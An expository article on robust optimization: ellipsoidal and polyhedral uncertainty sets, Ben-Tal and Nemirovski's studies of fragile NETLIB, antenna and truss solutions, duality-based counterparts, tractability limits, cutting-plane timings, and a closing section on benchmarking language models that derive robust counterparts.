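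Suppose the mean of each scaled deviation in the original purchasing problem is uncertain and could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The planner adds full protection against the means, 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2, to the ellipsoidal protection of 6 against the scatter, for an extra reserve of 8. If the planner instead knows that the distributions are symmetric and that small errors are more likely than large ones, they can divide the original 6 by √3, to about 3.5, and keep the same 1.1 percent guarantee.

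Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved a general theorem for intersections of finitely many ellipsoids. If the intersection is bounded and some point lies strictly inside all of them, the robust counterpart of a linear program is a second-order cone program. The proof uses duality, as the split of w does. For ellipsoids centred at zero, of the form ‖Qᵢζ‖ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, k, the protection level is the minimum of

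‖v₁‖ + … + ‖vₖ‖ subject to Q₁ᵀv₁ + … + Qₖᵀvₖ = w.

Their definition of an ellipsoid includes shapes that are flat in some directions or unbounded in others, such as the strip between two parallel planes. The theorem therefore also covers every bounded set described by linear inequalities, including the box.

### The case for ellipsoids

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski preferred ellipsoids for several reasons. Ellipsoids and their intersections form a wide family that can approximate more complicated sets. A modeller who has a few scenarios, for instance, can use the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. Representing a set by a list of scenarios works poorly, because even a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners to list. An ellipsoid also takes only a centre and a matrix to describe. That compactness helps less when the errors are correlated, because a full covariance matrix for 1,000 coefficients has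 about 500,000 distinct entries to estimate.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's main argument for ellipsoidal sets was computational. Almost any reasonable convex set gives a linear program a counterpart that is tractable in theory, but they distinguished this from being able to solve large problems in practice. With an ellipsoidal set, the counterpart of a linear program is a second-order cone program, which new interior-point methods could solve with roughly the same computational effort as a linear program of similar size. For quadratic and semidefinite problems, ellipsoidal sets do not always give tractable counterparts.

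The statistical argument is the most persuasive, because it gives a reason to choose ellipsoids even if other shapes were equally easy to compute with. Independent errors partly cancel, and the square root in the formula measures how much. The square root also makes diversification beneficial, which the box does not. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's problem with 150 shares, the ellipsoidal counterpart maximizes the expected return minus Ω times a bound on its standard deviation. This closely resembles Harry Markowitz's theory of portfolio selection, which uses the variance instead.

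The choice of Ω is subjective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski suggest solving the problem for several values and picking the best compromise between "safety" and "greed". In the share problem, the expected profit and its standard deviation changed slowly once Ω was above 1, so their choice of 1.5 mattered little. At Ω = 1.5, the general bound on the probability of a shortfall is 32 percent, which is too weak to be very useful. A normal approximation for the evenly split portfolio gives about 7 percent.

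### The price of the square root

The ellipsoidal counterpart of a linear program is not itself a linear program. This is a modest inconvenience for continuous problems, but it matters more when some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers handle such problems by branching, which means solving a long sequence of continuous problems that differ only slightly. Linear programming suits this well because the solution of one problem is a useful starting point for the next. The interior-point methods used for ellipsoidal counterparts benefit much less from a good starting point.

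The square root can also destroy the structure that makes some integer problems easy. Suppose a driver has two routes to a junction. Route A takes exactly 10 minutes, and route B takes 9 minutes with an error of up to 2. With Ω = 1, the robust times are 10 and 11, so A is better. The road beyond the junction takes 10 minutes with an error of up to 5. The whole trip then has a robust time of 20 + 5 = 25 minutes via A, and 19 + √(2² + 5²) ≈ 24.4 minutes via B. The best trip therefore uses B, which standard shortest-path algorithms discard at the junction. These algorithms still work with a box set, because each road's worst-case time replaces its nominal time.

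The other weakness is that the probability bound assumes the errors are independent. If one fuel price moves all 100 costs together, and each item costs either 0.8 or 1.2, the reserve of 106 falls short half the time instead of at most 1.1 percent of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of costs raises the standard deviation of the total from 2 to 6.6, and under a normal approximation the reserve then falls short about 18 percent of the time. A modeller who knows the correlations can build them into the matrix P, but they are often harder to estimate than the error bounds.

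The errors must also have light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. Bounded errors always meet this condition. If the modeller knows only the mean and standard deviation of the total, the best general bound on the probability that the total exceeds its mean by more than Ω standard deviations is 1/(1 + Ω²). This is 10 percent at Ω = 3, and reducing it to one in a million requires an Ω of about 1,000. In a 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore advised modellers to derive ellipsoids from probabilities only when they have strong reasons to believe that the errors are random, with a known light-tailed distribution.

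## What small data errors did to real designs, 1997 to 2002

Protection against data errors is worthwhile only if the errors do real damage and the protection doesn't make the solution much worse. Between 1997 and 2002, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined both conditions on a standard collection of linear programs, on antenna designs and on a load-bearing structure. Books and lecture courses on robust optimization still open with their results.

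### Constraint 372 of PILOT4

NETLIB is a public collection of about 100 linear programs, mostly from real applications, that developers use to test solvers. One, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Its constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387405. In the optimal solution found by CPLEX, a commercial solver, only eight of these variables are nonzero. One has a coefficient of exactly 1 and contributes 104,958.3 to the sum. The other seven have negative coefficients, such as −8.598819 and −1.712592, and together contribute −104,934.9. The total is 23.4, so the constraint holds with nothing to spare.

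Coefficients like −8.598819 probably describe a technological process, and Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that anyone knows them to more than three or four digits. They treat the coefficient 1 as exact because it seems to reflect the structure of the model. If the other seven are all wrong by 0.1 percent in the unfavourable direction, the sum falls by 104.9. The violation is then about 450 percent of the right-hand side. (The 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues gives the size of these errors as 0.01 percent, which must be a slip, since errors that small could cause a violation of only 45 percent.)

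Random errors are almost as harmful. When the seven errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 percent, the solution violates the constraint half the time. In 18 percent of 1,000 samples, the violation exceeded 150 percent of the right-hand side. The published average violation of 125 percent matches the arithmetic only if the average includes just the samples that violate the constraint.

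### The NETLIB study

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) asked the same question of 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. The files do not record which coefficients are uncertain, so the study used a mechanical rule. A coefficient counted as exact if it equals a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, such as 0.25 or 1/3. All others, such as 0.946049, were called "ugly" and treated as uncertain.

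Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2020), in *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization*, describe the test in detail. For each inequality aᵀx ≤ b, they evaluated the nominal solution x* with the index

(aᵀx* + ε√(Σ aⱼ²xⱼ*²) − b) / max(1, |b|),

where ε is the relative size of the errors and the sum covers only the uncertain coefficients. The square-root term is the ellipsoidal protection level with Ω = 1. The index is meant to give the typical size of a violation, but it is somewhat pessimistic. If the errors are spread evenly, the square-root term equals 1.7 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds only about 4 percent of the time. This hardly matters for violations of several hundred percent, but it does for problems near the study's threshold, which classed a nominal solution as unreliable if any constraint had an index above 5 percent.

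With errors of 0.01 percent, the nominal solution was unreliable in 19 of the 90 problems, and in 13 of those, at least one constraint had an index above 50 percent. The highest index, 210,000 percent, was for another constraint of PILOT4. With errors of 1 percent, the nominal solution was unreliable in 27 problems.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then solved robust counterparts of the problems that had failed. With errors of 0.1 percent, every problem had a robust solution, and protection never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. The table shows the loss for six of the problems.

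| Problem | 0.01% errors | 0.1% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT4 | 0.07% | 0.95% | 9.47% |
| GREENBEA | 0.04% | 0.50% | 5.08% |
| FINNIS | 0.01% | 0.28% | 3.27% |
| 80BAU3B | 0.01% | 0.19% | 2.23% |
| PILOT87 | 0.00% | 0.17% | no robust solution |
| SHARE1B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the first four problems, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the errors, or slightly faster. The often-quoted 1 percent limit on the loss therefore depends largely on the choice of 0.1 percent as the size of the errors. With errors of 1 percent, four problems had no robust solution. In a later experiment on PILOT4, which was set up differently, the loss was 7 percent with errors of 2 percent.

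Interval and ellipsoidal sets gave similar results on these problems, although the ellipsoid was far cheaper for the 100 purchases. A few large terms dominate constraint 372, so its errors average out little, which may explain the similarity. At the nominal solution, the interval set requires a slack of 105 in this constraint, and an ellipsoid with Ω = 3 would require 182.

### Antennas that depend on exact weights

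An antenna array combines the signals of several elements, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. The array's diagram is a function D of direction, and its sensitivity in a given direction is proportional to D². The design problem is linear because the array's diagram is the weighted sum of its elements' diagrams.

Ben-Tal and colleagues used 40 concentric rings with radii from 0.1 to 4 wavelengths. For such rings, D depends only on the angle above the horizontal. They required D to lie between 0.9 and 1 from 77 to 90 degrees, and minimized the sidelobe level, the largest absolute value of D between 0 and 70 degrees. On a finite grid of angles, this problem is a linear program with 41 variables.

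The nominal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018. But in 100 simulations with random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the weights, the level was between 97 and 536. With errors of up to 2 percent, it was between 2,469 and 11,552.

As in constraint 372, the cause is cancellation. Each ring's diagram is at most π in absolute value, so errors of 0.1 percent can produce a level of 536 only if the absolute values of the weights add up to more than 170,000. In the nominal design, the rings' large contributions cancel almost completely.

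Errors in the weights act like errors in the coefficients, so the usual robust counterparts apply. For errors of 0.1 percent, the ellipsoidal design has a sidelobe level of 0.065 and the interval design 0.110, and in simulations both stayed within 0.001 of these values. With errors of 2 percent, 20 times larger than the designs were built for, the levels rose only slightly, to at most 0.071 and 0.115, although the ellipsoidal design missed the main-beam requirements by up to 0.009.

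With this protection, the result was 0.065, or 3.6 times the nominal optimum of 0.018. In a least-squares version of the problem, the average error rose from 0.014 to 0.025. Nemirovski gives a smaller example with a central disc and nine rings, where the aim is to match a target diagram that varies between 0 and 1. The largest deviation from the target is 0.0589 in the nominal design and 0.0815 in a design that is robust to errors of 1 percent, a loss of 39 percent. Nemirovski argues that the nominal figure is imaginary, because with errors of just 0.1 percent the nominal design misses the target by 57 on average. The robust antenna is therefore the one to build, and a large loss relative to the nominal optimum can reflect an unrealistic optimum more than a wasteful robust design.

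### A truss under stray loads

A truss is a structure of thin elastic bars joined at nodes. The designer divides a fixed amount of material among the possible bars to make the truss as stiff as possible under a given load. A truss is stiffer when its compliance, the energy it stores when the load deforms it, is lower. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, proposed a model that also accounts for small "occasional" loads.

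Their example is an arm fixed at its left end, with a single force pulling down at the right end. The possible nodes form a 9 × 9 grid. In units where the nominal design has a compliance of 1 under its intended load, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that a stray force one-tenth as strong could raise the compliance above 3,360. Compliance grows with the square of the force, so if the truss were equally stiff against the stray force, the compliance would be only 0.01. The truss is therefore more than 300,000 times softer in the worst direction than in the direction it was designed for.

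The robust design used only the 12 nodes that appear in the nominal truss. Two of these are fixed, so a stray load consists of 20 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical force at each of the other ten. The uncertainty set contained every stray load with a total length of up to one-tenth of the intended load. The resulting truss has a compliance of 1.0024 under the intended load, 0.24 percent higher than that of the nominal truss, and at most 1.003 under any stray load in the set.

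### Why protection was often cheap

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski attribute the small loss in the objective to the set of nearly optimal solutions, which is often large in applied problems. A solver that ignores uncertainty accepts even tiny improvements in the objective, so it ends up on the boundary of this set, where a slight change in the data can break a constraint. Solving the robust counterpart is a way to find a point deeper inside the set.

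A small trading problem shows how a slight data error can make an optimal plan infeasible. A trader needs to end the day with at least 1 tonne of a metal, which costs 1 per tonne, and can resell up to 10,000 tonnes at 1.000001 per tonne. Buying 1 tonne and selling nothing costs 1. The optimal plan is to buy 10,001 tonnes and sell 10,000, which costs 0.99. Trading less would cost between 0.99 and 1, so the optimal plan takes the most risk to save at most 0.01. If deliveries then turn out 0.1 percent short, the trader misses the requirement by 10 tonnes. A robust plan buys 1.001 tonnes, sells nothing and costs about 1.1 percent more than the nominal optimum.

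SHARE1B fits this description well. Errors of 0.01 percent gave its nominal solution an index of 257 percent. Protecting against errors 100 times larger changed the objective only from −76,589.32 to −76,589.29. The truss also fits. For the other NETLIB problems, the explanation is partly circular, because a robust solution within 1 percent of the optimum is itself a nearly optimal solution with some slack. The antennas fit less well, since their robust designs are far from the nominal optimum.

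Protection is cheap only when there are also alternatives to choose from. The planner with 100 items to buy must buy them all, so each unit of protection adds a full unit to the reserve.

### How far the results generalize

The rule for picking uncertain coefficients can misclassify them in both directions. It treats a forecast yield of 0.85 as exact because 0.85 equals 17/20, but treats the number of kilograms in a pound, 0.45359237, as uncertain although it is exact by definition. The index also treats the right-hand side b as exact, which leaves out errors in demand forecasts. A modeller who knew where the numbers came from might have found either more fragility or less.

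Another limitation is that the study treated all coefficients in equality constraints as exact, because a fixed decision can rarely satisfy an equation for several values of its coefficients. But equations also contain measured coefficients, and the low costs in the table include no protection against errors in them. In practice, some variables in an equation may adjust once the true coefficients are known, which the basic robust counterpart does not allow.

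The 13 worst problems are also not independent evidence. Five have names beginning with PILOT. Three others, SCFXM1, SCFXM2 and SCFXM3, have the same worst index, and the second and third have exactly two and three times as many constraints and variables as the first. The study convincingly shows that tiny errors can ruin the solution of a realistic problem, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

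The relative size of a violation also depends on what it is measured against. A shortfall of 105 in constraint 372 is 450 percent of the right-hand side but only 0.1 percent of the quantities the constraint compares. If these quantities are flows of material, an operator might correct the shortfall with a minor adjustment. If the constraint is a physical balance and no adjustment is possible, the plan fails.

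Ben-Tal and Nemirovski allowed stray loads only at the nodes of the nominal design, so their robust truss has no guarantee against a force elsewhere, such as in the middle of a bar. Allowing loads at every point of the original grid would not work, because a truss cannot resist a force at a node that none of its bars reach. In *Global Optimization of Robust Truss Topology via Mixed Integer Semidefinite Programming*, Yonekura and Kanno later proposed a model in which the uncertain loads depend on the design.

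The uncertainty set in the truss problem was also a compromise. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski wanted protection against the intended load and a ball of small stray loads, but they needed a robust counterpart that a solver could handle efficiently. They therefore used the smallest ellipsoid centred at zero that contains all these loads, which also includes many combined loads.

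## Which robust counterparts can be solved, 1998 to 2026

A modeller may have to compromise on the uncertainty set, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did for the truss, depending on the set's shape and how the uncertain data enter the constraint. For linear constraints, a single method based on duality handles almost every set of practical interest.

### The duality recipe

The robust form of a linear constraint is

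āᵀx + max {wᵀζ : ζ in the set} ≤ b,

where w again has the entries wⱼ = δⱼxⱼ. Suppose that linear inequalities Dζ ≤ d describe the set, and that the set is bounded and not empty. For a fixed x, the maximum is then a linear program in ζ, and its dual is to minimize dᵀy subject to Dᵀy = w and y ≥ 0. By strong duality the two programs have the same value, so the constraint becomes

āᵀx + min {dᵀy : Dᵀy = w, y ≥ 0} ≤ b.

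The modeller can now delete the word "min". A minimum is at most some number exactly when at least one feasible y has a value no higher than that number. The decision x is therefore robust exactly when some y satisfies

āᵀx + dᵀy ≤ b, Dᵀy = w, y ≥ 0.

Since w is linear in x, these constraints are jointly linear in x and y, and the solver finds both. If k inequalities describe a set of L deviations, each robust constraint adds k variables and L equations.

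If x and y satisfy the new constraints and ζ belongs to the set, then wᵀζ = yᵀDζ ≤ yᵀd because y is nonnegative, so the original constraint holds at ζ. Any feasible y therefore proves that x is robust, even if y does not minimize yᵀd. Strong duality is needed only to show that every robust x has such a y, so the new constraints exclude no robust decision.

Suppose a trader will buy 3 units of crude oil and sell 2 units of diesel. Each price may differ from its forecast by up to 1, but the two errors, ζ₁ for crude and ζ₂ for diesel, never differ from each other by more than 0.5. The trader's cost exceeds the forecast by 3ζ₁ − 2ζ₂. A box set requires a protection level of 5, for the case where crude is 1 above its forecast and diesel 1 below, but the limit on the difference rules this case out. The excess cost equals ζ₁ + 2(ζ₁ − ζ₂), so it is at most 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the errors (1, 0.5)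 reach this value. The coefficients 1 and 2 are the nonzero entries of y, the weights on the inequalities ζ₁ ≤ 1 and ζ₁ − ζ₂ ≤ 0.5. If the trader has not yet fixed the quantities, the solver finds the weights along with them.

The recipe also works when conic constraints describe the set. Let K be the cone of nonnegative vectors, a product of second-order cones or the cone of positive semidefinite matrices, and let the set contain every ζ for which some u puts Pζ + Qu + p in K. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, prove that x is robust exactly when some v in K satisfies

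āᵀx + pᵀv ≤ b, Pᵀv = −w, Qᵀv = 0.

For the easy half, any two members of one of these cones have a nonnegative inner product, so 0 ≤ vᵀ(Pζ + Qu + p) = pᵀv − wᵀζ. The error wᵀζ is therefore at most pᵀv.

The counterpart of an uncertain linear program is therefore a linear program if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, a second-order cone program if second-order cone constraints do, and a semidefinite program if semidefinite constraints do. In the last two cases, the theorem also requires a point that strictly satisfies the constraints describing the set. Without such a point, strong duality can fail, in which case the new constraints are still safe but may reject some robust decisions.

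The extra variables u can make a description much shorter. Describing the set |ζ₁| + … + |ζₙ| ≤ 1 in terms of ζ alone takes 2ⁿ linear inequalities, one for each pattern of signs. With u, the conditions −uⱼ ≤ ζⱼ ≤ uⱼ and u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ 1 are enough. For n = 50, this reduces the number of inequalities from about 10¹⁵ to 101.

### The tractability principle

Some sets have no short description of this kind, but a solver may still be able to work with them. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski covered these sets with a more general rule they called the tractability principle. It relies on a separation oracle, a routine that takes a point and either confirms that it belongs to a given convex set or returns a linear inequality that every point in the set satisfies and the given point violates. If the oracle is fast, a solver can minimize a linear function over the set in polynomial time, under mild technical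 conditions.

According to the principle, a fast separation oracle for the uncertainty set yields one for the set of robust decisions. Given a candidate x, the first oracle can be used to maximize wᵀζ over the uncertainty set and find the worst data vector a. If x satisfies aᵀx ≤ b, it satisfies the constraint for all data in the set. Otherwise, the second oracle returns the inequality aᵀx ≤ b, which x violates and every robust decision satisfies. With this second oracle, the solver can minimize the cost over all robust decisions.

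The same reasoning shows that the only real source of difficulty in robust linear programs is maximizing a linear function over the uncertainty set. Checking whether a decision is feasible requires this maximization, so if the maximization is hard, the robust counterpart is hard too.

The uncertainty set need not be convex. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. In the purchasing problem, 100 costs that are each either 0.8 or 1.2 therefore give the same counterpart as 100 costs that can each take any value from 0.8 to 1.2. Whether the counterpart can be solved depends on whether a solver can work with the convex hull.

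### Quadratic and semidefinite constraints

Consider the quadratic constraint

(a₁x₁)² + … + (aₙxₙ)² ≤ 1,

where the vector a can lie anywhere in a parallelotope, the n-dimensional version of a parallelogram, centred at zero. To check the single decision x = (1, …, 1), one must determine whether every a in the parallelotope has length at most 1, or in other words whether the parallelotope fits inside the unit ball. This problem is NP-hard. A parallelotope is an intersection of n strips, which count as ellipsoids under the broad definition that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use. They conclude that intersections of ellipsoids, which cause no trouble in linear constraints, can make a quadratic counterpart intractable.

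The longest vector in a parallelotope always ends at a corner, and in 50 dimensions there are more than 10¹⁵ corners. If the edges are parallel to the coordinate axes, all the corners are equally far from the centre and checking one is enough, but finding the longest vector can be hard when the shape is tilted.

With one ellipsoid instead of several, the quadratic case has an exact solution. The modeller describes the ellipsoid by vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and the slack in the constraint is then a quadratic function of u. An additional variable t turns it into a quadratic form Q(t, u), in which every term has degree two. This form must be nonnegative whenever t² − ‖u‖² ≥ 0. By a classical result called the S-lemma, that is true exactly when some number λ ≥ 0 makes

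Q(t, u) − λ(t² − ‖u‖²)

nonnegative for all t and u. A single extra variable thus replaces infinitely many conditions, and after one more standard step the requirement becomes a semidefinite constraint on x and λ.

For semidefinite constraints, even one ellipsoid can make the counterpart NP-hard. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider the requirement that I − (u₁A₁ + … + uₖAₖ) be positive semidefinite for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, where I is the identity matrix. For the worst u, this means that

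(zᵀA₁z)² + … + (zᵀAₖz)² ≤ (zᵀz)²

for every vector z. Their proof chooses the matrices so that the largest value of the left side answers a question about whole numbers c₁, …, cₘ: can they be split into two groups with equal sums?

The proof uses only vectors z with zᵀz = m. All the squares except the last add up to m² − (z₁⁴ + … + zₘ⁴), which is largest when every entry of z is 1 or −1. The last square is largest when c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ = 0. Both parts can reach their maxima together only if some choice of signs makes this sum zero. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the signs (1, 1, −1) do so and the total reaches 2m² − m = 15, but for 3, 5 and 9 no signs work and the total stays below 15. A fast method for solving such counterparts would therefore also decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

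These results apply to whole families of problems, and individual problems may be much easier to solve. In the truss problem, the uncertain load appears in only one row and one column of the matrix. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that the robust counterpart for an ellipsoid of loads can then be written as an ordinary semidefinite program. A finite list of scenarios is also easy to handle, since the modeller can write the constraint once for each scenario.

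### Concave and convex dependence on the data

Most of these results follow from whether the constraint function is concave or convex in the uncertain data. Protecting a constraint f(a, x) ≤ 0 against uncertain data a means maximizing f over a. An uphill search reaches the maximum if f is concave in a, but if f is convex in a, the search can stop at one corner of the uncertainty set when another is higher. The squared length of a vector is convex, and so is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which determines whether a semidefinite constraint holds. Linear constraints are much more manageable because a linear function is concave as well as convex.

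In 2015, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial gave a general formula for the concave case, based on an extension of linear programming duality known as Fenchel duality. It needs two functions of a new vector v:

- s(v), the largest value of aᵀv over all a in the uncertainty set;
- g(v, x), the smallest value of aᵀv − f(a, x) over all a, whether or not they belong to the set.

By the definition of g, f(a, x) ≤ aᵀv − g(v, x) for every a and v. For data in the set, f is therefore at most s(v) − g(v, x). Fenchel duality adds that the best v makes this bound equal to the true maximum, provided that the set and the region where f is defined overlap in their interiors. So x is robust exactly when some v satisfies

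s(v) − g(v, x) ≤ 0.

The "min" over v disappears for the same reason as before.

The advantage of the formula is that s depends only on the set and g only on the constraint. A modeller can derive each of them once and combine them freely. Take the constraint aᵀx − ‖a‖²/2 ≤ b, which is concave in a. Its counterpart is

s(v) + ‖x − v‖²/2 ≤ b for some v.

If each aⱼ lies between −1 and 1, then s(v) = |v₁| + … + |vₙ|. If a lies in a ball of radius Ω, then s(v) = Ω‖v‖, and nothing else changes. With x = 3 and a single coefficient between −1 and 1, the best choice is v = 2, which gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. This equals 3a − a²/2 at the worst coefficient, a = 1.

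When a constraint is convex in the uncertain data, the worst case lies at a corner of the uncertainty set, if the set has corners. *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions* (2015) describes how Bienstock and Özbay used this fact in 2008 to set inventory levels, adding constraints for only some of the corners instead of listing them all.

The same paper warns that modellers often use a simpler reformulation without mentioning that it is too cautious. Suppose demand can be up to 1 unit above or below the stock, and each unit of surplus or shortage costs 1. The true worst-case cost is 1, but a model that puts a separate fixed bound on each cost gives 2, because it adds the worst surplus cost to the worst shortage cost even though the two cannot occur together.

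### Levels of conservativeness

A safe approximation accepts only robust decisions, but it may reject some of them. To measure this, Ben-Tal and colleagues multiply all possible deviations from the nominal data by a factor ρ, where ρ = 1 gives the original uncertainty set. The level of conservativeness is at most α if the approximation accepts every decision that is robust for ρ = α. For example, if the original errors are up to 1 percent and α is π/2, or about 1.57, the approximation accepts only decisions that are robust to errors of up to 1 percent, and it accepts every decision that is robust to errors of up to 1.58 percent.

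One such method approximates a semidefinite constraint over a box. The matrix A₀ + ζ₁A₁ + … + ζ_LA_L, whose terms depend on x, must be positive semidefinite whenever each ζᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The approximation requires matrices Xᵢ such that Xᵢ − Aᵢ, Xᵢ + Aᵢ and A₀ − (X₁ + … + X_L) are all positive semidefinite. Each Xᵢ bounds the effect of ζᵢAᵢ for every allowed ζᵢ, so the sum of the Xᵢ bounds the combined effect. For 1 × 1 matrices, the smallest valid Xᵢ is |Aᵢ|, and the method gives the exact box counterpart of a linear constraint. Larger matrices may need an Xᵢ that exceeds the actual effect in some directions.

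The table lists the known guarantees. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts.

| Constraint | Uncertainty set | Level of conservativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | One ellipsoid | 1 (exact) |
| Quadratic | Box | At most π/2 |
| Quadratic | Ellipsoids with a common centre, total rank R | At most √(3.6 + 2 ln R) |
| Semidefinite | Box, each Aᵢ of rank 1 or 2 | At most π/2 |
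| Semidefinite | Box, largest rank μ of 3 or more | At most π√μ/2 |
| Semidefinite | Ball, L deviations, M × M matrices | At most the smaller of √L and √M |

The third bound grows very slowly with the total rank, from about 3.6 at a rank of 100 to less than 6.1 at 15 million. The bounds for boxes do not depend on the number of deviations. This independence is useful in control engineering, where a change in one entry of a system's matrix usually affects the constraint through a matrix of low rank. For the standard stability conditions that rank is at most 2, so the bound is π/2 even though the exact problem is NP-hard.

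Ben-Tal and colleagues consider a moderate level acceptable because modellers seldom know the size of the errors precisely. That argument is convincing for a factor of 1.57 but less so for a factor of 6. In the NETLIB study, PILOT87 had a robust solution for errors of 0.1 percent but none for errors of 1 percent, so enlarging the set makes the problem infeasible somewhere in that range. However, the two factors are upper limits, and an approximation may do much better on a given problem. The robust least-squares antenna in the previous section came from an approximation of this type.

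### Cutting planes

Cutting-plane methods are an alternative to duality for solving robust counterparts. *Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) describes such a method, which starts with the nominal problem. It solves the current problem, then searches the uncertainty set for the data that violate a constraint most. If it finds a violation, it adds the constraint for those data and repeats both steps; otherwise it stops.

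In the purchasing problem with Ω = 3, the nominal reserve is 100. The worst vector in the ellipsoid has ζᵢ = 0.3 for every item, which raises the total cost to 106. Adding the constraint t ≥ 106 gives a reserve of 106, and the second search finds no violation. Larger problems may need thousands of cuts.

Fischetti and Monaci (2012), in *Cutting plane versus compact formulations for uncertain (integer) linear programs*, timed both approaches with the commercial solver CPLEX. They allowed errors of 1 percent and used a budgeted set, in which up to Γ coefficients per constraint reach their worst values. They tested 34 linear programs from the NETLIB collection and 33 problems with integer variables from the MIPLIB collection. The table gives average times in seconds, counting runs that reached the 1,800-second limit as 1,800.

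| Problems and method | Γ = 1 | Γ = 10 | Γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, duality | 5.01 | 2.12 | 3.33 |
| Linear, cutting planes | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Integer, duality | 4.86 | 17.97 | 58.71 |
| Integer, cutting planes | 158.00 | 151.28 | 112.96 |

Most of the large speed advantage of cutting planes over duality on linear programs comes from a few problems that have no robust solution. With Γ = 1, the problems PILOT and DEGEN3 took 90 and 63 seconds by duality, but 4.5 and 0.7 seconds with cutting planes. In both, the cuts made the problem infeasible fairly quickly. For the 27 problems that do have a robust solution, duality took 0.39 seconds on average and cutting planes 0.46. Much of the cutting-plane average comes from one very large problem, STOCFOR3. Without it, the averages are 0.27 seconds for duality and 0.17 for cutting planes.

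Duality has a clearer advantage with integer variables. Fischetti and Monaci point out that a solver with all the information about robustness from the start can simplify the problem better and makes better choices when it branches. Duality finished every run in the table, whereas cutting planes failed to finish six of them. The comparison leaves out eight problems that neither method could solve within the limit for some value of Γ.

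Later comparisons do not show that either method is better in general. *ROmodel* (2021) presents a modelling package that offers both methods and tests them on several applications with 30 instances each. The median time was 74 milliseconds for duality and 330 for cutting planes. The exceptions were a pooling problem, on which cutting planes did significantly better, and a facility location problem with an ellipsoidal set, which cutting planes solved but duality could not solve within 10 minutes. *Mean Robust Optimization* calls the performance of the two methods comparable, citing *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization* by Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin.

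The practical advantage of cutting planes is often flexibility, since the method needs only the worst data for a given decision, however the modeller finds them. Fischetti and Monaci also apply it to a covering problem, where the goal is to find the cheapest collection of groups that together contain every required item. Each chosen group has a known probability of dropping out, and every item must still be covered with high probability. Because each group either drops out or doesn't, finding the worst case means solving a small integer program. They mention crew scheduling, where a crew may not show up, as one possible application.

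### Methods that call a nominal solver

A cutting-plane method adds constraints in every round, so the problems it solves get larger. In 2015, Ben-Tal, Hazan, Koren and Mannor proposed a method that solves only problems of the nominal type. This is useful if the nominal problem has an efficient solver and the robust counterpart does not. Their method treats the task as a repeated game. In round k, the solver finds a decision xₖ that is feasible for the current data aₖ. The method then moves the data a small step in the direction that increases the constraint function f most. If this takes the data outside the uncertainty set, the method moves them to the nearest point in the set. After T rounds, it outputs the average of the decisions.

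The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of decisions made one after another with feedback. Suppose f is concave in the data and convex in x, the set has diameter D, and the gradient of f with respect to the data has length at most G. With a suitable step size, the average of f(a, xₖ) is then at most the average of f(aₖ, xₖ) plus GD/√T, for any fixed a in the set. The average of f(aₖ, xₖ) is at most zero because each xₖ was feasible for its own data aₖ. Since f is convex in x, its value at the final decision, the average of the xₖ, is at most the average of f(a, xₖ). The final decision therefore violates the constraint by at most GD/√T for any data in the set.

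The method needs about (GD/ε)² calls to the solver to keep the violation below ε, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many calls. The method is better suited to rough solutions of very large problems than to hard constraints in engineering, unless the modeller tightens the constraints slightly to absorb the remaining violation.

### Reformulation by language models

Deriving a counterpart by hand requires some training in duality, and researchers have begun to use language models for it. Bertsimas and Margaritis wrote an expert prompt for the task and tested it on seven case studies. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, AutoRO-Bench. In its main task, the model receives a linear program in mathematical notation, with a box, budgeted or polyhedral set for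 each uncertain row, and writes the counterpart. A stronger model then turns the answer into code. The answer counts as correct if the resulting optimal value agrees with the true one to within 0.0001.

Chen and colleagues also developed AutoREM, which gives a model notes on how to handle each type of constraint. A second model writes the notes based on failed derivations. AutoREM keeps a change to the notes only if the first model then solves the failed problem and still solves every problem in a small sample it had already solved. The final notes have only eight entries. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, averaged over three runs.

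| Test problems | Model alone | Expert prompt | AutoREM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 random problems, 2 to 5 variables | 87.5 | 92.7 | 97.4 |
| 32 problems based on the model's known errors | 70.8 | 83.3 | 94.8 |
| 32 random problems, 6 or 7 variables | 76.0 | 79.2 | 85.4 |

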